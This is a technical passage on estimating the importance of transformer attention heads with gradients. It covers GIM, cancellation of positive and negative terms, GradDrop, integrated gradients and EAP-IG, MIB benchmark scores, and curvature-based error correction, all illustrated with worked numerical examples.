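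One of GIM's two other changes to the backward pass is to treat the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. Otherwise, removing one component would shorten the vector, and the rescaling would amplify the remaining components and hide part of the removal's effect.

It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that may depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues give the example of an input of 3, a query of $4\times3 = 12$ and a key of $5\times3 = 15$. Setting the input to zero lowers the query-key product from 180 to 0, but the gradient estimate of the effect is $3\times(4\times15 + 12\times5) = 360$, which halving corrects. They acknowledge that halving is too coarse when a component affects one factor more than the other. For example, if a head affects only a later query, the method would halve a correct estimate at the query-key product and halve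 it again where the model multiplies attention weights by values.

The main test of the raised temperature used the self-repair cases. For Llama-3.2-1B on a fact-checking dataset, Edin and colleagues removed the two largest attention scores separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. The gradient with the raised temperature was closer to the joint effect than the ordinary gradient. Results on other models and datasets were similar. But they chose these cases because the attended tokens had similar effects on the metric, so the test does not show how the method behaves when those effects differ.

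The temperature of 2 has little theoretical basis. Edin and colleagues chose it from results for one model on two datasets. They found that the best temperature varied between models and datasets, and that very high temperatures made the results worse.

The raised temperature seems to matter less than the other two changes. One experiment measured how much the output changed when the highest-scoring input tokens were replaced with blanks. On a question-answering dataset with Llama-3.2-1B, the full method got 0.69. Leaving out the constant scaling factor reduced this to 0.36, and leaving out the halving reduced it to 0.45, but leaving out the raised temperature only reduced it to 0.68. For a small Qwen model on the fact-checking data, leaving out the raised temperature improved the result from 0.51 to 0.62.

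### One change or several together

The query and key correction estimates the effect of changing one query or key. GIM estimates the effect of changing several attention scores together. These effects can differ greatly, as in the example with weights of $[0.5, 0.5, 0]$ if each patch lowers the affected scores enough to remove attention to those tokens.

| Patch | True effect | Query and key correction |
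|---|---|---|
| One of the two keys | 0 | 0 |
| The query, lowering both scores | −1 | −1 |
| Both keys | −1 | 0, adding the two key scores |

GIM gives both tokens a positive score gradient, so it predicts a drop for all three patches. That is wrong for the single-key patch, but the direction is right for the other two. GIM's score would be a false positive when tested against single-key patches, and the two corrected key scores would be false negatives when tested against joint patches.

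Edin and colleagues defend the joint target with an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would be fatal. Stopping one soldier would not save the prisoner, so testing them separately makes both seem innocent. They accept that the right target depends on the question, and that the individual effect is correct if an intervention changes only one of the interacting scores.

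Ablating a single head can change several interacting attention scores together or only one of them. An earlier head that writes to the position of a later head's query can change all the scores in that row at once, and one that writes to the positions of both matching tokens changes both of their keys. In these cases, the joint change in scores is part of the true effect of removing the head. If the earlier head writes to only one of the two positions, the later head compensates, so the true effect is small. GIM assumes that all interacting scores change together, so it can overestimate the effect of such a head.

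## Cancellation: positive and negative terms that hide a head

A head can also get a score near zero even when none of the gradients behind it is small, because the score is a sum in which large positive and negative terms can cancel. These terms can come from different examples, token positions, or paths between the head and the output. A small total isn't always an error, because the true effects may cancel in the same way. It is a false negative only if removing the head has a large effect on the quantity the researcher wants to know.

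### Between examples

Gate gradients of +3 on one text and −3 on another average to 0, while their absolute values average to 3. As in the two-token example, the signed score can be right about the average loss but still give a false negative on whether the head matters for individual texts.

The true changes may also cancel less completely than the estimates. If the estimated changes are −3 and +3 but curvature makes the true ones −2 and +4, removing the head raises the average loss by 1, yet the signed score is still zero. The risk is high in a well-trained model, where every head's mean gate gradient is close to zero.

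Kramár and colleagues measured how far exact patching effects cancel over a set of prompt pairs. If $\Delta_n$ is a head's true effect on pair $n$, the cancellation ratio is

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_n \Delta_n\right|}{\sum_n |\Delta_n|}.$$

This measure of cancellation is 0 when all the effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. On the John and Mary prompts, effects of opposite sign were common. Kramár and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each pair's estimate before averaging, because small errors in estimates that nearly cancel could otherwise make an important component look unimportant. They did not test how many false negatives this prevents.

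Choi and colleagues give another argument for absolute values in pruning. To first order, removing a set of heads raises the average loss by at most the sum of their scores $I_h$. But this bound can be very loose, because the positive and negative gradients nearly cancel in a well-trained model.

A programming mistake can let gradients from different examples cancel even when the code takes absolute values. The machine-learning library PyTorch adds each new gradient to the stored one unless the program resets it. In the forum post *BERTology compute_heads_importance without zero grad*, a user points out that a Hugging Face script for scoring BERT's heads did not reset the gate gradients between batches. If two successive batches had gradients of 3 and −3, the stored values would be 3 and 0, and their absolute values would average 1.5 instead of 3. If both gradients were 3, the stored values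 would be 3 and 6, and the average would be 4.5, also instead of 3.

### Between token positions

The gate gradient sums the terms from all positions before any absolute value is taken. This suits pruning, because deleting a head removes its output at every position. If a head's output raises the metric by 4 at one position and lowers it by 3.9 at another, and the two effects don't interact, deleting the head changes the metric by only 0.1, so a small pruning score is correct. A researcher tracing how the model reaches its answer would still want to know about both positions.

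Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much cancellation across positions affects a ranking. They scored the connections between components of GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task in two ways. One method summed each connection's scores over positions and then took the absolute value for each prompt, while the other took the absolute value at each position before summing. The two lists of the top 1% of connections differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for lists made with the same method on different subsets of the data. For the top 10%, the figures were 12.1% and 2.3%.

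Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found milder cancellation in five Pythia models. In their task, the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", followed later by "A B C", and has to continue with "D". When they summed the signed scores over positions, only 7–13% of the total absolute score cancelled. The task probably leaves little room for cancellation, because the two prompts differ at only five positions, and the last of these, where the model makes its prediction, accounted for 64–74% of the absolute total. The two studies also measured different things, and a small loss in the overall total can still move individual connections a long way down the ranking.

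Adding absolute values over positions can cause the opposite error. A head with a score of 1 at each of 50 positions gets 50, while a head with a score of 30 at one position and zero elsewhere gets 30. Haklay and colleagues checked for this by comparing the sum of absolute values with the largest absolute value at any position. The top 1% of connections under the two measures differed in 17.5% of entries, about as much as in the cancellation test.

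They avoid both problems by scoring each position separately and letting a circuit include a connection at some positions but not others. In GPT-2 small, on prompts that ask for a year later than a given one, the resulting circuits matched the model's behaviour about as well with far fewer connections. Part of this reduction comes from leaving out connections at positions where they do nothing, which would make circuits smaller even if no scores cancelled.

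Positions are harder to compare across prompts of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into spans by role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They add the signed scores within each span and average the sums over prompts. This prevents cancellation between spans, but terms can still cancel within a span or across prompts.

For ordinary text, the loss is usually an average over many next-token predictions, which adds another sum in which terms can cancel. A head may help with some predictions and hurt others, and the gate gradient combines these effects. If the gradients for separate predictions are independent with mean zero, their average over 1,000 predictions is typically about a third as large as their average over 100. Gate-gradient scores from texts of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable. Scoring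 each prediction separately would avoid this, but it requires a derivative for each one.

### Between paths

A head's output affects the model's prediction directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that read it. The two effects can oppose each other. For instance, a head's output may directly raise the logit of "Mary" but also cause a later layer to lower it.

Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, so the true total is 0.5. The direct path is nearly linear, but the indirect path goes through softmaxes and activation functions. If the first-order estimate makes the indirect effect 5% too large, it becomes −9.975, and the estimated total is 0.025, one-twentieth of the true total. When only the indirect effect is misestimated, the relative error of the total is the relative error of the indirect effect multiplied by the ratio of the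 indirect effect's size to the total's, here $5\%\times 9.5/0.5 = 95\%$.

An equal error in the other direction gives an indirect effect of −9.025 and a total of 0.975, nearly twice the true value. Exact patching would reveal this overestimate.

Most of the cancellation in this example is real, since removing the head changes the output by 0.5, not 10. The head's score of 0.025 is a false negative only when compared with 0.5. This matters if the other heads have effects well below 0.5, because the head then belongs near the top of the ranking, but its score may put it near the bottom.

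You can measure a head's direct effect separately by holding the later layers' outputs fixed. This takes little compute, but it misses every head that works only through later layers. A head's output at positions before the last has no direct effect on the next-token prediction, so any cancellation there is between indirect paths.

### GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues designed GradDrop to find heads and neurons hidden by cancelling paths. In the backward pass, the gradient splits at each layer. One part continues along the residual stream, and the other goes through the layer's own computation. GradDrop blocks the second part in one layer at a time:

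1. Run the clean and contrasting prompts forward and store the outputs, as in attribution patching.
2. For layer $\ell$, run backward on the clean prompt with the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream set to zero.
3. Use this gradient to compute a score $\hat\Delta_h^{(\ell)}$ for every head.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all $L$ layers, then combine the absolute values:

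$$\hat c_h = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat\Delta_h^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

A head's final score is the average of $\hat c_h$ over the set of prompt pairs. The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the head's own layer blocks all of the head's paths, which makes that layer's term zero. A head with only a direct effect therefore keeps its ordinary score.

In a model with 12 layers, suppose the estimated indirect effect of −9.975 all passes through layer 9. Blocking layer 9 leaves the direct effect of 10. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten layers leaves the total at 0.025. The GradDrop score is

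$$\frac{10 + 10\times 0.025 + 0}{11} = 0.93.$$

This is nearly twice the true effect of 0.5, but the head is no longer hidden. If the indirect effect were spread evenly over five later layers, the score would be the same, because blocking each layer would remove a fifth of that effect.

GradDrop cannot distinguish near-cancellation from complete cancellation. If the direct and indirect effects were exactly 10 and −10, the true effect would be zero, but the score would still be 0.91. GradDrop can also lower scores slightly. A head whose whole effect passes through one later layer loses one of its 11 nonzero terms and keeps 10/11 of its ordinary score. Because the method averages absolute values, its scores do not show whether a head raises or lowers the metric.

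The method needs $L$ backward passes for each prompt pair in addition to ordinary attribution patching. Blocking a layer does not change the gradients above it, so a program can reuse them and recompute only the gradients below. This reduces the extra work to the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$ backward passes, or 6.5 for a 12-layer model.

The evidence that cancelling paths caused the false negatives comes from feed-forward neurons in Pythia-12B, on the prompts about cities and countries. Kramár and colleagues took the three largest false negatives that GradDrop corrected and divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for all neurons with a direct effect. A ratio far above 1 means that indirect effects cancel most of the direct effect, as in the example above, where the ratio is 20. This explanation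 fits the first two neurons. The third has no direct effect, so its false negative must have another cause, possibly indirect paths that cancel each other.

GradDrop helps less when researchers average scores over many prompt pairs, because a close cancellation on one pair is often absent on another. Suppose the same head has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −8 on a second pair. With the same 5% error, the estimate is 1.6 and the true effect is 2. Over both pairs, the average estimate is 0.81 and the average true effect is 1.25, so the ordinary score recovers 65% of the true value, compared with 5% on the first pair alone. GradDrop still needs its extra backward passes for every pair.

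Opposing paths also matter for pruning. If an engineer removes the later heads that produce the indirect effect of −9.5, removing the earlier head will change the output by 10. The engineer can't detect this from an ordinary gate gradient, even one that estimates the current effect of 0.5 perfectly. GradDrop may help, but Kramár and colleagues tested it only for locating behaviours.

### Signed, absolute and per-position scores

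Which head ranks highest can depend on where we take absolute values. In the table below, each pair of numbers gives a head's scores at two positions in one text. The last column gives the sum of the absolute values over positions, averaged over texts.

| Head | Text 1 | Text 2 | Signed average | Absolute value per text | Absolute value per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
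| B | 3, 0 | −3, 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3, −3 | 3, −3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The signed average ranks A highest, which always changes the metric in the same direction. Taking absolute values per text ranks B highest, which has a larger effect on the metric for each text but no consistent direction. Taking absolute values per position ranks C highest, although deleting C would not change the metric for either text if the estimates are right.

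Random errors with mean zero increasingly cancel in a signed average as the number of texts grows, but not in an average of absolute values. Suppose one head scores 3 on every text, while another head's scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Over 100 texts, the second head's signed average will usually be within 1 of zero. Its mean absolute score will be about 4, which ranks it above the first head, and adding more texts will not change this.

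That ranking may be correct if the second head's true effects vary this much. But if most of the variation comes from errors in the first-order estimate, the absolute score gives a high rank to a head that does very little. The gradients alone aren't enough to distinguish the two cases.

Taking absolute values at each position adds still more noise. If a head has independent errors with standard deviation $\tau$ at 100 positions, the absolute value of their sum averages about $8\tau$, while the sum of their absolute values averages about $80\tau$. Per-position scores are therefore best for studying individual positions. For pruning whole heads, they are noisier and include effects that would cancel out when the head is ablated.

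The sign can matter for circuits too. The benchmark in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) ranks connections by signed score for the measure that rewards performing the task as well as possible, and by absolute score for the measure that rewards behaving like the full model. Nikankin and colleagues observed that the absolute ranking can select too many connections that hurt performance, so they tried reserving part of the circuit for the highest positive scores. On the validation data, this brought the circuit closer to the full model in three of six combinations of model and task and made the match worse in the other three, even though they had tuned the reserved share on the same data.

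### How much the scores vary between samples

Scores differ from text to text, so the ranking of heads depends on which texts a researcher uses. The existing measurements of this variation are for connections between components, not whole heads. A head's first-order output score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing connections, so it may vary either more or less than those scores do.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) compared exact effects with first-order estimates in GPT-2 small. For each connection, they divided the standard deviation of its score across inputs by the absolute value of its mean. This ratio was often close to 0.5 for exact effects but above 1 for first-order estimates. The estimates generally had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but their means were reduced by a larger proportion. Scores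 with opposite signs on different inputs would shrink the mean, but the ratio alone does not show that this happened.

The average can still be usable when the ratio on single inputs is 1. Its relative standard error is the ratio divided by the square root of the number of inputs, so 100 independent inputs reduce it to 10%. Exact effects with a ratio of 0.5 reach the same precision with 25 inputs. Choosing a cutoff among similar scores causes larger problems, because small changes in the scores then move many connections across it.

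Méloux and colleagues measured this with bootstrap resampling, which draws new datasets from the original one with replacement. They made 100 such datasets and found a circuit for each, using scores that average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.561, where overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections. The overlap was higher, about 0.8, when the researchers generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

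Combining the scores differently across inputs also changed the result. On the task about later years, in an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from several methods with one reference circuit. The overlap was 0.571 when they summed the scores over inputs and 0.086 when they took the median. Both circuits had an error rate of 0.20. They contained only 16 and 10 connections, so changing a few could alter the overlap considerably.

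Some of this instability does not come from gradients. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits with exact patching, and repeated searches under the same conditions still gave different results. For connections involving attention, the overlap ranged from 0.70 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.32 in the largest. But the unstable connections are often the least important ones. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the same connections with gradients, 59–84% of those found under only one condition ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size.

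Nikankin and colleagues used resampling to remove unstable connections before building a circuit. Across 10 samples, 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 small had both positive and negative scores on the John and Mary task, as did 6.5% in a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions. Their filter keeps a connection only if a confidence interval around its mean score lies on one side of zero. The spread of the resampled means already measures the uncertainty of the mean, but their method divides it by the square root of the number of resamples. This makes the interval too narrow for 95% confidence, so the filter keeps some connections whose sign is still doubtful.

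On the validation data, the filter improved task performance in all six combinations of model and task, but in four of them it made the circuit's behaviour less like the full model's. A connection whose sign varies may be noise, or it may help on some inputs and hurt on others. A circuit needs connections of the second kind to reproduce everything the model does.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. For head scores, this check takes almost no extra computation, because a program that saves each head's signed score on every text can resample the saved scores without running the model again. It can also use the same scores to compute the signed average, the mean absolute score and the cancellation ratio of the estimates.

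## Integrated gradients over attention weights

A gate gradient is the slope at a head's actual output, so it misses any effect that appears only partway to the replacement value. Integrated gradients average the slope along the path between the two values. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in 2017 to measure how much each input of a network contributes to its prediction. Later researchers applied it to attention weights and to the connections between heads.

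### Averaging the slope along a path

Let $\alpha$ be the strength of a head's attention, from 0 (removed) to 1 (normal). Suppose the metric is $M(\alpha) = \min(2\alpha, 1)$, which rises steadily until attention reaches half strength and is then flat. Removing the head lowers the metric by 1, but the gradient at full strength is 0, so an estimate based on that gradient alone would be 0.

Now suppose we divide the path into 20 equal steps and take the gradient at the midpoint of each, $\alpha = 0.025, 0.075, \dots, 0.975$. The first ten gradients are 2 and the last ten are 0, so the average of all 20 is 1, which is the full effect.

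This works because the slopes along a path add up to the total change:

$$M(z) - M(z') = \int_0^1 \nabla M\big(z' + \alpha(z - z')\big)\cdot(z - z')\,d\alpha.$$

With enough steps, the estimate gets as close to the true effect as we like. With few steps, it matters where in each step we take the gradient. For the S-shaped function from the first section, with an actual output of 4, the estimates are:

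| Gradients used | Estimated drop |
|---|---|
| 1, at the actual output | 0.071 |
| 5, at the end of each step | 0.388 |
| 20, at the end of each step | 0.459 |
| 5, in the middle of each step | 0.482 |
| True drop | 0.482 |

Giving each head its own path would take 20 forward and backward passes per head to estimate an effect that ablation measures exactly in one forward pass. Practical methods therefore move many heads along the path together, which changes what the scores measure.

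### Self-attention attribution

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, scale all the attention matrices in one layer together. Let $A_h$ be the matrix of head $h$'s attention weights, and let $F$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For each layer, the method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and store the attention matrices of all heads in the layer.
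2. For $k = 1, \dots, 20$, multiply all of these matrices by $k/20$, run the rest of the model, and compute the gradient of $F$ with respect to every attention weight in the layer.
3. Average the 20 gradients and multiply each average by the actual weight. With $m = 20$ and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, this gives

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h = \frac{1}{m}\,A_h \odot \sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\left(\tfrac{k}{m}A\right)}{\partial A_h}.$$

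4. Take the largest entry of $\mathrm{Attr}_h$ as the head's score for this text, and average the scores over texts.

For the 12 layers of BERT, integrated gradients takes 240 backward passes per text, while the gate gradient takes one. A program can process the scaled copies of the attention weights as a batch, and Hao and colleagues report that a 128-token text takes about one second on an Nvidia V100 graphics card.

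The attributions can differ greatly from the attention weights. In one example, a BERT head attended strongly to the marker that separates two sentences, but those weights had small attributions. The model had classified the pair as a contradiction, and the largest attributions linked "don't" in the first sentence to "I know" in the second.

### The pruning test on BERT

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on four datasets. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another in MNLI and RTE, whether two sentences mean the same in MRPC, and whether a text is positive or negative in SST-2. They scored the heads on 200 held-out examples and pruned the lowest-scoring heads first. For comparison, they also pruned by the Taylor score, which is the gate gradient of Michel and colleagues, and by the exact drop in accuracy from removing each head alone.

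Pruning by attribution worked much better than pruning by accuracy drops, and about as well as pruning by the Taylor score. The largest reported advantage over the Taylor score was on MNLI with a tenth of the heads left, where attribution gave about 60% accuracy and the Taylor score about 40%. MNLI has three possible answers, so 40% is not far above guessing.

This gap may not come from averaging along a path, because the two scores also differ in their metric (the probability of the correct label versus the loss) and in how they combine attention weights (the largest entry versus the absolute value of the sum). A fair test would change only one of these three at a time.

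Pruning experiments give better evidence that the method finds heads that matter. Removing the two highest-scoring heads from every layer caused an extreme drop in accuracy, whereas keeping only those two in each layer left accuracy at nearly 97%. Ranking heads by their average attention weights separated important heads from unimportant ones less clearly.

The scores also depend on the task. They correlated strongly between MNLI, RTE and MRPC, which all compare two sentences, but the important heads for SST-2 differed from those for RTE and MRPC. Recomputing the scores after every removal, as *Greedy-Gnorm* recommends, would mean repeating all 240 backward passes each time.

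### What the attributions add up to

Because scaling a head's attention weights is equivalent to scaling its gate, the entries of $\mathrm{Attr}_h$ add up to the head's average gate gradient while all the gates in the layer rise from 0 to 1 together:

$$\sum_{i,j}\left(\mathrm{Attr}_h\right)_{ij} \approx \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial g_h}\right|_{\text{all gates in the layer}\,=\,\alpha} d\alpha.$$

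Adding these sums over all the heads in the layer gives the effect of removing the whole layer's attention. A single head's sum is its share of that joint effect, which can be very different from the effect of removing the head alone. The table shows this for two simple layers with two heads each. In one, either head is enough to produce the answer, so $F = \min(g_1 + g_2, 1)$, and in the other, both heads are required, so $F = g_1 g_2$.

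| Drop in $F$ | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| True, removing one head | 0 | 1 |
| True, removing both heads | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated for each head by its gate gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Estimated for each head by the path average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In both layers, the gate gradient matches the single-head effect and the path average does not. The path average can still be the better pruning score, because when either head alone is enough, it gives both a positive score, while pruning by gate gradient could remove both. This may partly explain why attribution did better on MNLI when few heads remained.

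A head's largest entry does not measure its contribution to the layer's total effect. A head with ten entries of 0.05 contributes 0.5 to the total but scores only 0.05. A head with one entry of 0.3 and one of −0.3 makes no net contribution, yet it scores 0.3. The rule favours heads that rely on a single pair of tokens over heads that gather a little from many. Choi and colleagues suspect that the gate gradient misses heads that concentrate on a few decisive words, and taking the largest entry could help to keep them.

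The scaled attention matrices are also unnatural. At $\alpha = 0.3$, for example, each row sums to 0.3 instead of one. The later layers were not trained on such weakened attention, but 19 of the 20 gradients are computed with it. A path from a contrasting prompt's attention weights to the actual ones would avoid this problem, because a blend of two rows that each sum to one also sums to one. However, it would measure the effect of changing where the heads attend instead of the effect of removing them.

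### Path averages between two prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied path averaging to the scores for connections between components. Their method is called EAP-IG, for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, the vectors that enter the first layer, and runs the model on each blend. If $e$ and $e'$ are the clean and contrasting embeddings, the score for the connection from head $a$ to head $b$ is

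$$\hat\Delta_{a\to b} = \sum_i \left(z'_{a,i} - z_{a,i}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial x^{(b)}_i}\right|_{e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')}.$$

The method uses the same change in the head's output as ordinary attribution patching and differs only in the gradient. With $m = 5$, it takes five backward passes for the whole model, however many layers the model has.

Only the embeddings follow a straight line. The head's output curves between its two values while everything else in the model also changes, so taking more steps doesn't bring the score closer to the true effect of patching that connection. A variant that blends the activations themselves, one layer at a time, stays closer to the original formula, but it needs more passes for deeper models. In tests by Hanna and colleagues, this variant performed about as well as blending the embeddings.

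Unlike ordinary attribution patching, the method works with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because it computes most of its gradients at blended inputs, where the gradient of the divergence is not zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They built a circuit from the highest-scoring connections, patched all the others with activations from the contrasting prompt, and measured the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remained. Circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from plain gradients on every task. When the model had to supply the country for a capital, their faithfulness was higher by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. For subject–verb agreement, circuits from plain gradients failed completely until they contained about 1,000 connections, because they missed the connection from the embeddings to the first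 feed-forward layer. On the John and Mary task, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the metric was the logit difference, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

EAP-IG was generally better than plain gradients at picking out the top 50 or so connections, which helps more with finding circuits than with pruning. Its gains did not come from better estimates overall. Its errors were not consistently smaller, and the difference between the methods was tiny compared with the errors. Its scores correlated more strongly with the exact effects, with a correlation above 0.8 on every task, but its ranking of all connections agreed less well with the exact ranking.

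A few integration steps seem to be enough. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300, but Hanna and colleagues got similar circuits with any number above two. They suggest this is because two related prompts are closer together than an image and a blank image, the usual endpoints in earlier work. Averaging the gradients from the clean and contrasting prompts also did well, and EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement, so most of the benefit may come from using information from both prompts.

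EAP-GP, Zhang and colleagues' method, uses gradients to choose a path intended to avoid the parts of the straight line where the model's output barely changes. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits that keep about 0.8% of the connections.

| Task | Plain gradients | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 55.6% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 90.2% | 93.7% | 96.2% |
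| Countries and capitals | 44.0% | 74.9% | 83.5% |

The advantage shrinks as circuits get larger. With 3.2% of the connections, the scores for countries and capitals are 87.1%, 92.0% and 94.2%.

### Scores on a common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare such methods on the same models and tasks. The tasks are the John and Mary sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

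The benchmark also measures faithfulness. If $m(C)$ is the logit difference from circuit $C$, $m(N)$ the one from the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the one with every component patched, then

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and summarise the results in two numbers. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, and higher is better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful connections can outperform the full model. The circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and $f = 1$, so 0 is best.

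The table gives averages over 11 combinations of model and task. The performance ratios come from Edin and colleagues, whose GIM method changes the backward pass instead of averaging over a path.

| Connection scores | Performance ratio | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradients | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Path average, blended activations | 1.30 | 0.09 |
| Path average, blended embeddings | 1.56 | 0.07 |
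| GIM | 2.13 | Similar to path averages |

Path averaging clearly raises the performance ratio but hardly changes the distance. Its small advantage in distance comes from one combination, the John and Mary task in Qwen-2.5, where blending the embeddings lowers the distance from 0.15 to 0.02. Over the other ten combinations, the two methods are about equal in distance. Only the performance ratio uses signed scores, so Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM does better on the ratio because it separates helpful connections from harmful ones better. Path averaging may do better for the same reason.

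Scores for whole components, such as heads, are more relevant to head pruning. For these, path averaging reduced the distance in 10 of the 11 combinations, and the average distance fell from 0.39 to 0.32. Mueller and colleagues also tested a small model they had trained to use a known circuit. They measured how often a randomly chosen connection in the circuit scored higher than one outside it. For whole-component scores, path averaging raised this from 0.30, which is worse than chance, to 0.62. It made less difference for connection scores, where plain gradients got 0.73, blended embeddings 0.71 and blended activations 0.81.

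A method can do well on the benchmark even if its scores do not match the effects of single ablations. Exact patching of each connection had a distance of 0.02 on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, but 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of this. They also point out that the effect of patching one connection may not predict the effect of patching many together, which is what the benchmark tests.

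Implementations of the same method can take gradients at different points. By the formula above, EAP-IG with one step is the same as plain attribution patching, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that this does not hold for the benchmark's version. A comparison of step counts should therefore state where the gradients are taken.

### A single gradient at the midpoint

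For small changes, one gradient halfway along the path can replace the whole average. *Whose Effect Is It?* derives this from a Taylor expansion around the midpoint. Let $\bar z$ be halfway between $z$ and $z'$, and let $\delta = z' - z$. Then

$$M\left(\bar z \pm \tfrac12\delta\right) = M(\bar z) \pm \tfrac12\nabla M(\bar z)\cdot\delta + \tfrac18\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta \pm \cdots$$

Subtracting the expansion at one end from the expansion at the other cancels the second-order terms and leaves $\nabla M(\bar z)\cdot\delta$ plus terms of third order and above. The midpoint estimate is therefore exact if the metric is quadratic along the path.

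Averaging the gradients at the two ends is also exact for a quadratic. To leading order, its error is twice the midpoint error and has the opposite sign. Simpson's rule adds one third of the two-end estimate to two thirds of the midpoint estimate, so these leading-order errors cancel.

*Whose Effect Is It?* tested the midpoint gradient on the last layer's output at the final position. Replacing that whole state has the same effect as changing the prompt, so the true effect is easy to measure. In 13 models, the median error of the average estimated effect ranged from 0.05% to 3.8%. On sets with every prompt pair in both orders, the usual gradient is equivalent to the two-end average, and its error had the opposite sign to the midpoint error in 880 of 882 cases. The approximation was less accurate in another model, Gemma-2-9B, mostly because it passes its logits through a function that levels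 off at high values.

This was an easy test, because only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits come after the patched state. A patch to a head inside the model can also change a later softmax. Suppose it changes the gap between the two inputs of a two-token softmax from 8 to −8. The true change in attention weight is almost 1, but the midpoint estimate is 4, because the curve is steepest there. The gradient at the starting point gives only 0.005. Five steps along the path, using the gradient at the end of each step, give 0.95.

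For head scores, the midpoint gradient also needs a separate backward pass for each layer, with all the gates in that layer set to 0.5. This takes 12 passes for BERT instead of 240. But like the full path average, it estimates each head's share of the layer's joint effect. In the two-head example, when both heads are needed, it gives each head 0.5, although removing either one lowers $F$ by 1. A curvature correction, covered in the next section, can instead improve the estimate of each head's own effect.

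## How large the first-order error is, and correcting it with curvature

The first-order estimate is exact when the metric changes at a constant rate over the whole step from a head's actual output to its replacement value. Any error comes from curvature, the rate at which that slope itself changes. Let $m(t) = M(z+t\delta)$ be the metric after a fraction $t$ of the step, so that $t=0$ is the normal model and $t=1$ is the ablated one. Then

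$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,m''(t)\,dt.$$

Curvature near the start of the step contributes most to the error, because it changes the slope for the rest of the step. If the curvature never exceeds $c$ in absolute value, the error is at most $c/2$.

### Which heads come close

A head's output is added to the residual stream, so any nonlinearity in its effect on the metric comes from later functions: softmaxes in later heads, activation functions, rescaling steps and, if the metric is a log-probability, the final softmax. Heads in the last layers have fewer of these functions after them. Zhang and Wang estimated how quickly the curvature changes along the step for every head in GPT-2 small. The median fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. In Gemma-2-2B, however, the medians were between 0.0001 and 0.0009 throughout the network, so the effect of a late head is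 not always closer to linear than that of an early one.

Zhang and Wang also compared estimates with exact patching for several kinds of component. The table gives median relative errors in Pythia-410M, before and after a curvature correction that the following sections explain.

| Patched value | First-order error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Output of one head | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |
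| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |

The first-order estimate is therefore good for a typical head. It is less accurate for the residual stream, which supports Nanda's argument that small components are easier to approximate.

The error also depends on what replaces the head's output, and the replacement that gives the smaller error differs between models. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, the median error was 13.2% when replacing the output with zero and 4.9% when replacing it with the head's output on another prompt. In Pythia-410M, it was 9.4% with zero and 13.3% with the output on another prompt.

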